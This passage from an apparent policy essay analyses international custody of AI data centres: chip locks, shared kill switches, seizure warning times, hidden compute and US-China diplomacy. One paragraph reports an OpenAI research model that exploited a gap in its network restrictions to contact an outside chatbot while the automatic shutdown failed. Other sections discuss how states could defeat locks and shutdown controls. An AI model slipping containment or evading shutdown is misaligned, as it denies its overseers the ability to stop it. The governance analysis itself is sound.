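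Ansari adopts an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in April 2026, the chips would be widely deployed between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. The second period allows for replacing older chips throughout the industry, so an international agency that needed locked chips only for its own sites could be faster. However, a host government could still bring in unlocked chips from elsewhere.

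Adding devices to existing chips might also save time. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then retrofit it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider retrofitting promising but list tamper-proof server enclosures among the tasks still to be done. They interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could probably get round devices on or beside the chips until research makes substantial progress.

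Harack, Trager and colleagues compared whole agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They did not think states could yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies, which is probably the closest of their categories to a shared kill switch. They rated that only a "maybe" even if states first made five years of serious effort. Governments could therefore open a jointly owned data centre years before they could trust its kill switch. The host would have its best chance to seize the centre in those years, much as the United States would have kept its plants during the early stages of the 1946 plan.

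Waiting also carries a risk. Three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominate the manufacture of advanced chips, and governments could require them to fit locks to the chips at the factory. Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the research is finished.

### Why a company's own switch is different

Fast shutdown systems exist inside AI companies. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, which tracks model workloads across the company's research computers.

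The system resembles a licence that expires quickly. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that each job needs permission whenever it asks a model for more output. If someone has marked the job as stopped, the system refuses its next request. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the computers briefly store earlier permissions. The system also refuses all requests if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it.

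This is good evidence that a large research operation can stop quickly when its owner wants it to, but much weaker evidence about a seizure. OpenAI can update the software, repair the network and send someone into the building, and its staff want the switch to work. A rival government's switch would have to work against the people who control the building. If soldiers took over an OpenAI data centre and made the engineers cooperate, they could presumably run the chips without Control Room. A foreign government would therefore need to know how long a lock could resist someone trying to remove it, whereas the 35 seconds measure only how fast the system responds to its owner.

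A shutdown switch can fail even when the owner controls it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI research model used a gap in its network restrictions on 20 September 2026 to contact an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A foreign government trying to disable a seized data centre would have no one inside to stop a run by hand.

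American legislators have proposed a kill switch for the host government's use. In July, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By late November, Congress had not passed the bill, and Lieu wanted it approved before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

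Such a law could help the American government control a company. It would not protect Canada or Japan if the American government seized an international data centre, because the official who could order a shutdown would work for that government.

### What physical possession allows

Ansari divides likely attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. A host state is the hardest to stop because it has specialised laboratories and, after a seizure, the chips and as much time as other governments allow. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against such an attacker.

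To guard against states, Ansari recommends locks that leave evidence of tampering, since an unbeatable lock is unrealistic. This is sensible when a state wants to cheat secretly and inspectors will return. After an open seizure, other governments already know about the violation, so they learn little from evidence of tampering. They need the lock to delay the host, and nobody can measure that delay without a working prototype.

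Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to defeat the locks on thousands of chips one at a time. If a laboratory could free 50 chips a day, for example, a centre with 100,000 would take 2,000 days, or more than five years. But a flaw shared by every chip could remove the need to defeat each lock separately. Ansari worries more about a flaw secretly introduced during design or manufacture than about attacks on individual chips.

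The model is harder to protect than the chips. The host would have to defeat the locks on thousands of chips to regain a whole data centre, but it might need to obtain the model's weights only once, because it could then copy the file to any computers it liked. The locks could therefore stop the host from training a new leading model on the seized chips without stopping it from running the existing model elsewhere.

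Other countries also have to trust whoever makes the locks. In Intelsat for AGI, the switches are meant to restrain the United States, whose companies design many of the leading chips. The other founders would want to check that the chips matched an agreed design and had no hidden way to bypass the lock. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to develop ways of comparing a scanned chip with its published design.

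### Misuse and the choice of threshold

A remote switch for disabling seized data centres could also be used against lawful ones. A government might threaten to use it in a trade dispute, or a criminal might steal the key used to sign shutdown orders. Such a threat would be serious if hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on the AI models run there. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for this reason, especially if a few chip-producing countries control it. The IAEA, by comparison, can inspect nuclear plants but cannot switch them off remotely.

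Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The number of approvals required matters a great deal. Suppose again that each of nine founders has a 2 per cent chance a year of wanting an unjustified shutdown, and that after one founder seizes a site, each of the other eight has an even chance of using the switch in time. The results below assume that all these decisions are independent.

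| Founders needed to stop the chips | Chance of an unjustified shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a seized site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | over 99% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 64% |
| 6 | almost zero | 14% |

Requiring two or three founders to agree before stopping the chips removes most of the danger of misuse and keeps most of the protection. Requiring six, the number Forethought suggests for unlocking the model, would make the switch nearly useless in an emergency. A project therefore needs a high threshold for unlocking weights and a low one for stopping chips. Real governments would not decide independently. If the five English-speaking founders always acted together, they could meet any threshold up to five whenever they shared a grievance.

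With expiring licences, the founders vote to keep the chips running rather than to stop them. If six of the nine founders had to renew each licence, any four could stop the chips by doing nothing. After an American seizure, five other governments would have to send the United States permission to continue, which is unlikely. The same rule could also stop the chips by accident in normal times. If each founder independently had a 2 per cent chance of missing a daily renewal, four or more would miss the same one about once in 54,000 days, or in about 0.7 per cent of years.

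A deliberate attack could be far more likely to succeed, since one faulty program might disable several founders' licensing systems at once. An attacker could succeed by blocking renewals, without stealing a key. Monthly licences would give the founders up to a month to repair the damage, but would also give a host that seized the chips up to a month of use. As a compromise, the founders could issue daily licences and keep a few emergency ones in reserve outside the host country. That reserve would need its own guards and voting rule, or the host could try to obtain the licences before seizing the chips.

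The founders could also limit the damage by giving each site its own switch and barring each host from voting on its own site. Canada and Japan could then shut down a seized American data centre without shutting down the others, and the United States could not block them. But if any two founders can shut down a site, American leaders would need only one other founder's support to retaliate against sites abroad.

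## How much warning and how much advantage would seizing AI compute give?

Suppose a government seizes the international data centre on its soil, the locks fail, and its engineers have the chips running within days without permission. The other members would then be in roughly the position the 1946 board expected states to be in after the seizure of an atomic plant. They would have had a warning and would have whatever compute is on their own territory.

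### What outsiders would see

Other governments would probably learn of a data centre's seizure as quickly as an atomic plant's. The foreign staff would report it, and the sites are too big to overlook. The Anthropic-Amazon centre at New Carlisle, the largest in a 2026 listing by the research group Epoch AI, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

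The host would also struggle to replace any chips it ruined while removing the locks. Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

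Outsiders would find it much harder to estimate how long they had if a host seized a data centre rather than a uranium plant. Experts who know a uranium plant can estimate how long the host would need to rearrange the equipment, enrich the material further and turn it into metal. At a data centre, the host only has to change the software, and the building would look the same from outside whether the chips were training a forbidden model, running an old one or sitting idle because the locks had held. Electricity use might offer a clue, since the load is fairly predictable during training and fluctuates more during other work, but a government that controlled the site could disguise the pattern.

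### Training a new model on seized chips

If the host has to train a model, it needs weeks or months. As an illustration, take a run of 10²⁷ operations, about twice the size of the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates, which produced xAI's model Grok 4. Suppose that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The time in seconds is

10²⁷ ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

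This comes to about 290 days on 100,000 chips, 58 days on 500,000 and 29 days on a million. New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and would need 41 days.

Suppose an international project has a million such chips. State A hosts half of them and eight other members share the rest equally, much as in Intelsat for AGI. Each of the eight has 62,500 chips and would need 463 days to complete the run alone. As in the atomic model, they take 14 days to react. The table ignores the time needed to start running a finished model.

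| What the two sides hold | A has its model | Rivals have theirs | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival holds the other half | day 58 | day 72 | 14 days |
| Eight rivals hold the other half and work separately | day 58 | day 477 | 419 days |
| Eight rivals pool their chips and lose 5% of their speed | day 58 | day 75 | 17 days |
| Both sides already have a usable model | day 0 | day 14 | 14 days |
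| Only A has a usable model; one rival holds the other half | day 0 | day 72 | 72 days |

The example treats 10²⁷ operations as a threshold, just as the atomic model treated 5 kg of material. This makes sense for a bomb, which needs only a certain amount of material, but no amount of compute is enough for AI in the same way. A state with more chips can train a larger model or run more copies of it, so a lead in days measures only part of A's advantage. If the eight rivals cannot work together, A also has eight times as much compute as any one of them on every later day.

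Larger data centres would shorten the warning. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued, a run that takes 58 days at the record site would take about 29 days at the record site seven months later.

### Whether the other hosts could work together

The eight rivals finish either 17 or 419 days after A, depending on whether they can train one model across all their sites. Companies already do this over short distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta has trained models on about 100,000 chips spread over several buildings since it developed Llama 4. Each building processes a different part of the data, and the buildings regularly combine their results. Only 11.3 per cent of the network traffic passes between buildings. Training across sites becomes harder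 when they are more than 200 km apart, because signals take longer and the links carry less data relative to what the chips produce.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger training run, of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, at 23 American sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Training would be at most 5 per cent slower than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. The obstacle for an international project is capacity, because each link would have to carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. A run of 10²⁷ operations is fifty times smaller and would need less capacity, but governments in Europe, Asia and North America could not lay the cables in the two weeks after a seizure. They would have to build the network beforehand and route it around A.

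A newer method needs far less network capacity. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each site trains its own copy of a model and sends fragments of its parameters, or weights, to a central computer, which merges them and returns the result. For models of up to 9 billion parameters, this matched ordinary training with about a hundredth of the data traffic. It also worked with a mixture of chip types, which would matter to eight governments that had bought different chips. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide.

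These models are small. Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, more than 160 times as many as the one Google DeepMind trained. Douillard and colleagues found that their method improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, but a government would take a risk by relying on this at a scale nobody has tried.

This training method has both a benefit and a risk for international custody. Training continues when a site drops out, so the remaining hosts could carry on after A seized its half, as long as the central computer was outside A. But every site has a complete copy of the model, so A would keep one.

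*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) already proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their compute for the sake of national independence. It mentions five European "gigafactories" planned for 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. On the assumptions above, one of them would need about 290 days for the run, and all five together would need 58. Their operators would have to practise working together first. Li and colleagues sped up training by as much as 65 per cent over Meta's production settings by rearranging how sites divide the work, so an arrangement that governments improvised in a crisis could waste a lot of time.

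### Model weights as a stockpile

Seizing a finished AI model shortens the warning far more than seizing extra chips does. A host that finds usable weights can skip training and has almost nothing left to make, so its rivals' warning falls from 58 days to the hours or days that engineers need to load the model. In the atomic case, a host that found bomb material in the vault could skip production but still had to make a weapon.

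The seized chips then determine how much work the model can do. For another illustration, suppose the model uses 10¹² weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word), with two operations per weight, and the chips run at 10 per cent of full speed. Each chip would produce 50 tokens a second. If one copy of the model works at that pace, A's 500,000 chips could run 500,000 copies at once. The number of copies a new site could run is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

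If every host has a usable copy, A's lead is only the 14 days the others take to react, but nobody gets any useful warning. This is the AI version of storing bomb-grade metal in every host country. The choice of sites can equalise the stocks without lengthening the time left after a seizure.

Unlike in the atomic case, some of the stock is public. Several developers publish their models' weights, so a government without the project's model would not have to start from nothing. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of model ability. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

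So in the last row of the table, the rival would have a somewhat older model running on day 14 and would need the next 58 days only to catch up. A state in 1946 could not have started with an older bomb in this way, because a bomb, unlike a model, cannot be downloaded.

But these gaps exist in a world where companies compete and publish. If a treaty stopped everyone except the international project from training leading models, the best public model would stay the same while the project's model improved. After two years, the public model a rival could fall back on would be more than two years old. Even without a treaty, Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. The longer custody succeeds, the more a host could gain by seizing the project's model, unless every member has a protected copy.

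### The compute that nobody has handed over

So far the example has included only the project's own chips. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Abecassis and colleagues put the shares at 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the European Union in 2025.

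Both Chinese figures are rough, as the gap between them shows. Abecassis and colleagues' chart includes about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) in the United States, China and the rest of the G7. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the chart probably covers only a sample. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in data of this kind as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

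The American government might also be able to influence compute outside the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Washington can give orders to all five. A strategic balance of sites would therefore depend on who owns the data centres as well as where they are.

A project could also take over the leading laboratories' data centres and still miss most AI compute, which Epoch AI thinks probably goes elsewhere, though the laboratories' share is growing. The total stock of compute is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year and a project took every existing chip but none of the new ones, it would hold 40 per cent of the world's compute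 after one year and 16 per cent after two.

China would find it especially hard to replace chips it had given up. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. If both countries handed over their chips and the arrangement collapsed, the United States could rebuild much faster, so China would have more reason to seize the chips held on its territory.

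Governments also cannot find some chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest is inferred and depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have found, which the estimate allows to be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

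Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, and inspectors might find many of them under a treaty with Chinese cooperation. Still, the estimate suggests roughly how many chips can slip past a determined state that designs most of them. In the training example, 660,000 chips in one place could finish the run in 44 days, but the smuggled chips are scattered. Reporters found dozens of sellers, one of whom described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips.

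### How much hidden compute is too much

A government with enough hidden chips does not need to seize anything. Suppose A hosts 500,000 of the project's chips and also has a secret stock. It can train its model quietly on the secret stock alone, or seize the project's chips and use both.

| Hidden chips | Secret run | Run after seizing 500,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 8 years | 57 days |
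| 50,000 | 579 days | 53 days |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 48 days |
| 250,000 | 116 days | 39 days |
| 500,000 | 58 days | 29 days |

If A has 10,000 hidden chips, it has to seize the data centre to get a model soon, which warns its rivals. If it has 250,000, seizing the centre would save 11 weeks but reveal what A was doing, so a patient government would leave the centre alone. Seizure therefore stops being a useful warning sign well before A has as many chips hidden as there are in custody.

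The limit depends on how quickly other governments expect to discover a secret run. If they were confident of finding one within a year, they could tolerate about 79,000 hidden chips, less than half of one per cent of the world's 17.1 million. Plan A's goal of tracing 98.5 per cent would leave about 257,000 untraced, enough for the run in under four months. (The planners' estimate of more than a decade was for an intelligence explosion, a much larger task than training one model.)

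The tolerable number of chips also falls as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed two-thirds fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability, 79,000 chips would become about 26,000 after one year and fewer than 9,000 after two. That rate is an assumption, but developers have made large, related efficiency gains. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Both figures concern the size and use of finished models more than the resources needed for training, so they support the claim that training is becoming more efficient but are weaker evidence of how fast.

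A stricter agreement takes fewer chips to break. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and methods keep improving. A thousand of the chips in the example could reach that limit in 29 days. Such a run would not produce a leading model today, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. It would matter more later if the same number of operations produced a more capable model.

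Scattered machines used to be a minor worry because training a large model across them was too slow. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek v3 over ordinary internet links would take 5,000 years with simple methods of sharing the work. But techniques such as Douillard and colleagues' greatly reduce the traffic between sites. These techniques would let honest hosts pool their centres, and could also let a cheater combine dozens of small hidden ones. Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that controls based on compute would make much less sense if distributed training or algorithms improved significantly.

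Even a modest stock of hidden chips is useful with a copied model. On the earlier assumptions, 50,000 hidden chips would need 579 days for the training run but could immediately run 50,000 copies of a smuggled model. An agreement that protected model weights poorly could therefore tolerate far fewer hidden chips than one that protected them well.

### What a short lead would be worth

With equal stocks, A gains 14 days. Whether anyone should care depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research on AI itself.

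Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems do this research, they could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Abecassis and colleagues similarly expect gaps between countries to widen as models accelerate their own development. A rough calculation shows how a short delay could produce a growing gap. Suppose that A's copies make research ten times as fast as before the seizure, that the speed then doubles every 30 days, and that B begins the same process 14 days later. When B starts, A is ahead by about five months of research at the old pace. By day 90 the gap is more than two and a half years, although B still reaches each result exactly 14 days after A. If A can use its lead to disable B's data centres, perhaps by hacking them, B will not reach the next result at all.

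This argument assumes that nothing else slows A down. If research became ten times as fast and stayed at that speed, the gap would settle at four to five months, about as far as open models already trail closed ones. AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and A's copies would be running on those same chips. Software ideas may leak, and followers can often reproduce a result with few resources once they know it is possible. A would also have to turn its research into weapons, factories or successful cyberattacks, while B might already have nuclear missiles and the coordinates of A's data centres. Bollfrass made a similar objection about small atomic arsenals.

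Recent experience partly supports the sceptics. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By that estimate, American companies had a lead more than ten times as long as the two weeks in the example, yet it did not let the United States dictate terms to China. But AI did much less of the research in those years than it would in an intelligence explosion. A two-week lead, worth little when people set the pace of research, could then be worth a great deal.

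The timing is awkward for international custody because a host could have the most to gain from a short lead while chip locks are still weak. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, and Ansari estimates that locked chips are unlikely to be in wide use before late 2031.

If B thinks there is even a modest chance that 14 days could be decisive, it has a reason to take over its own data centre at the first rumour that A is about to move. B can load its model within hours, so it would have far less time than a government in the atomic case to check whether the rumour was true.

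## Who would host and guard the facilities, and would the United States and China agree?

How easily a government could seize a data centre depends on factors such as which country it is in, who guards it and who supplies its electricity. The chips and models inside determine how much the government would gain.

### Rival, ally or third country

Suppose an agreement covers a large data centre that mainly serves American users. The table compares four places where it might stand.

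| Location | Who could most easily seize it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | The American government | Only locks and inspectors restrain the strongest member |
| China | The Chinese government | The United States could lose the chips, and perhaps the model, to its main rival |
| An American ally, such as Canada | The ally, or the United States with the ally's help | China would probably count the site as American |
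| A third country, such as Mongolia | The host or a stronger neighbour | The host could not defend the site |

An allied host is unlikely to seize the site, but it is also unlikely to resist if the United States tries to. Moving chips from Texas to Canada would therefore restrain the United States less than it might appear to.

Plan A puts American data centres in Mongolia so that China can destroy them, but an army close enough to destroy a data centre may also be able to capture it. The American chips would be locked to run only with China's permission, which would not stop China from using chips it captured. The United States could likewise capture and use the Chinese data centres in Canada. If both did this, the country with more compute abroad would lose more. The planners could fix this by making the chips require permission from their owner as well as from the rival.

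Both powers might find it easier to agree on a host where companies from each already work. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 to catalogue 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, and found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Norway is in NATO and Saudi Arabia is within range of Iranian weapons, which narrows the choice further. The sample is incomplete, and commercial ties with both powers are only weak evidence that a country would stay neutral in a crisis.

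Building can be slow even in stable countries. About 12 per cent of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, but the share was 27 per cent in Ireland and 25 per cent in France and the Netherlands.

### Guards, drones and electricity

If the host country provides the guards, the site is protected by the force most likely to seize it. Guards from the owner's country could protect a forbidden training run from the rival's inspectors or commandos, so Forethought suggested keeping the owner's forces away from the site. A small international guard like the one in the 1946 plan would avoid both problems but could do little more than raise the alarm.

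Guards on the ground offer little protection against an attack from the air. On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attacks damaged the buildings, interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

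The attacks support Plan A's assumption that a state can put a foreign data centre out of action without an invasion. They are weak evidence of whether a peacetime strike would stay limited, because the war had already begun. An attack on cooling equipment or transformers can stop a data centre while leaving many of its chips intact. That might be enough to interrupt a dangerous training run, but under Plan A the victim has to destroy the chips so that the violator cannot repair the site or move them elsewhere.

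A host would have to accept that foreign chips might draw it into someone else's war. Brookings lists reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defences as possible protection, but warns that they are costly and may fail against a sustained drone attack. But under Plan A, air defences that stop a third country's drones would also hinder the rival's strike. China could run the air defences around the American sites in Mongolia, which would protect them from other attackers without blocking a Chinese strike. American leaders might dislike this, but under Plan A they would already have accepted that China could destroy the sites.

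The host could also stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity, without sending any soldiers. The atomic plants of the 1946 plan would have supplied power to their hosts, whereas a data centre consumes it. Cutting the power would not give the host working chips, but the host could threaten to do so in a dispute over something else. Generators on site would help for as long as the host let fuel through.

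Governments could afford to follow the 1946 board's rule and choose the host country for strategic reasons, because electricity would cost much less than the chips. A site like New Carlisle, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and computing capacity equal to 700,000 H100s, would use about 9.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $580 million. The chips would cost $3.5 billion a year, assuming a price of $20,000 per H100-equivalent and a four-year life. Doubling the price of electricity would then raise the combined bill by only about 14 per cent.

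Finding enough electricity may be harder than paying for it. Brookings reports that grid connections can take years in parts of the United States, that some counties have stopped new data centres and that several states are considering moratoriums. These obstacles give American companies a reason to build abroad even without a treaty. Other governments are offering cheap energy, fast approval and subsidies to attract data centres, and Gulf states are also investing directly in AI infrastructure.

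Who pays for a facility also affects the risk that the host will seize it. A host that receives rent and taxes loses them if it expels the owners, while one that has paid for the chips will expect to use them and has a better excuse for seizing them.

### Whose law applies

A data centre run by a foreign company usually falls under at least two legal systems. The host country claims authority because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home government claims authority over the company. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

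American companies operated 18 per cent of the 775 projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the money invested. For projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Richardson and colleagues combined the 48 per cent with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

By this calculation, the American government could claim some legal authority over about 76 per cent of the world's capacity. The figure is rough because it uses investment as a measure of computing power, public sources miss much of what China has built, and 36 per cent of the investment had no identifiable operator.

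China would therefore not see a site in Kenya run by an American company as neutral, even if Kenya were neutral. Using an international operator instead would remove the American claim, provided that the treaty also protected the operator's staff and records from the courts of the staff's home countries. The host's claim would remain. A treaty could make the site legally inviolable, as embassies are, but the host would still control the roads and power lines.

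Sovereignty is a common reason for building data centres at home. Richardson and colleagues cite India's data centre policy and a European Commission plan as examples. Yet many governments accept foreign operators in practice, which suggests that not all of them would share Gromyko's objection to foreign management. But these arrangements are commercial, and a host can change its laws or let a contract end. Under custody it would give up that freedom, perhaps permanently.

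### American conditions on compute abroad

The May 2025 US agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the closest current example of leading AI compute being placed abroad under agreed conditions. The first phase of the Saudi deal covered 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips for the state-backed company Humain, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. The US government was also reportedly considering letting the Emirati company G42 have the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027. In August 2026 Brookings still treated it as uncertain whether the Gulf data centres would be realised.

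Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended that the recipients cut financial ties with American adversaries, meet strict security standards, regularly report where the chips were, and seek American approval before passing them on. They also recommended barring Chinese customers from training advanced models on the chips remotely. They wrote as the deals were announced and expected many of the actual terms to stay secret.

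Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered the threat of withholding future chips to be Washington's strongest means of enforcement, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. This threat should work well against a host that wants a long commercial relationship, but it is much weaker against a seizure. If a site's chips were evenly aged and lasted four years, the host would lose a quarter of them in the first year, while a training run might take two months. They also favoured dividing chips among several companies, because a government would struggle to nationalise and combine their data centres.

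The Biden administration's earlier AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a strategic balance of sites. It would have let each trusted American company place up to 7 per cent of its computing power in any one of a broad group of countries, so no single host among them could have seized more than that share. The rule was meant to protect an American lead, so it set no comparable limit on what stayed in the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

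A new American rule on remote access to chips shows how a government can cut off compute abroad. Export law used to cover sending a chip to China but not renting a Chinese customer the use of one in another country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to an official opinion of 2009, reaffirmed in 2014. BIS (2026), the American export control agency, said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipments.

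Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will give Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million on an official performance scale. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also covers chips that an operator switches to Chinese customers after the export. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

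Washington can thus deprive a Chinese company of compute in a third country without physical access to the data centre. But the rule depends on the operator's cooperation, and the chips keep working. A cloud company that wants to buy next year's chips will probably turn the customer away, but a government that had just seized a data centre and expected a decisive lead from it would care much less about future purchases.

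As the rule stands, a jointly held data centre that gave Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power would need American licences. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all possible third-country hosts. Its exception for buyers with American headquarters would not cover an international agency based in Geneva.

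Allies can lose access as well. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the American government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to it and to the more capable Mythos 5. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. An ally that hosted an American data centre would have good reason to ask for a guaranteed share of its computing power or a protected copy of the model.

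### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander argued that officials should use the talks to exchange technical methods, not to bargain as they would over arms control. They cited as a model the 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government thought this sensible for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Custody could not work this way, because neither government is likely to hand over its compute unless its rival does too.

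*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called on the two governments to discuss slowing AI development. It proposed an emergency channel, an agreed definition of a serious threat, a working group, open publication of safety research and a joint statement by the presidents. None of these steps would change who controls a data centre. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese state television had meanwhile said that talks would require both governments to distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition, and Washington to show that any rules also bound American companies.

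The two governments held their first dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that week, they announced that they would continue the talks and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

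Under custody, such a channel could help a government check a rumour of an imminent seizure. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards, in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against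 dangerous Chinese models, and that Chinese remote access to advanced chips "has been curtailed". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

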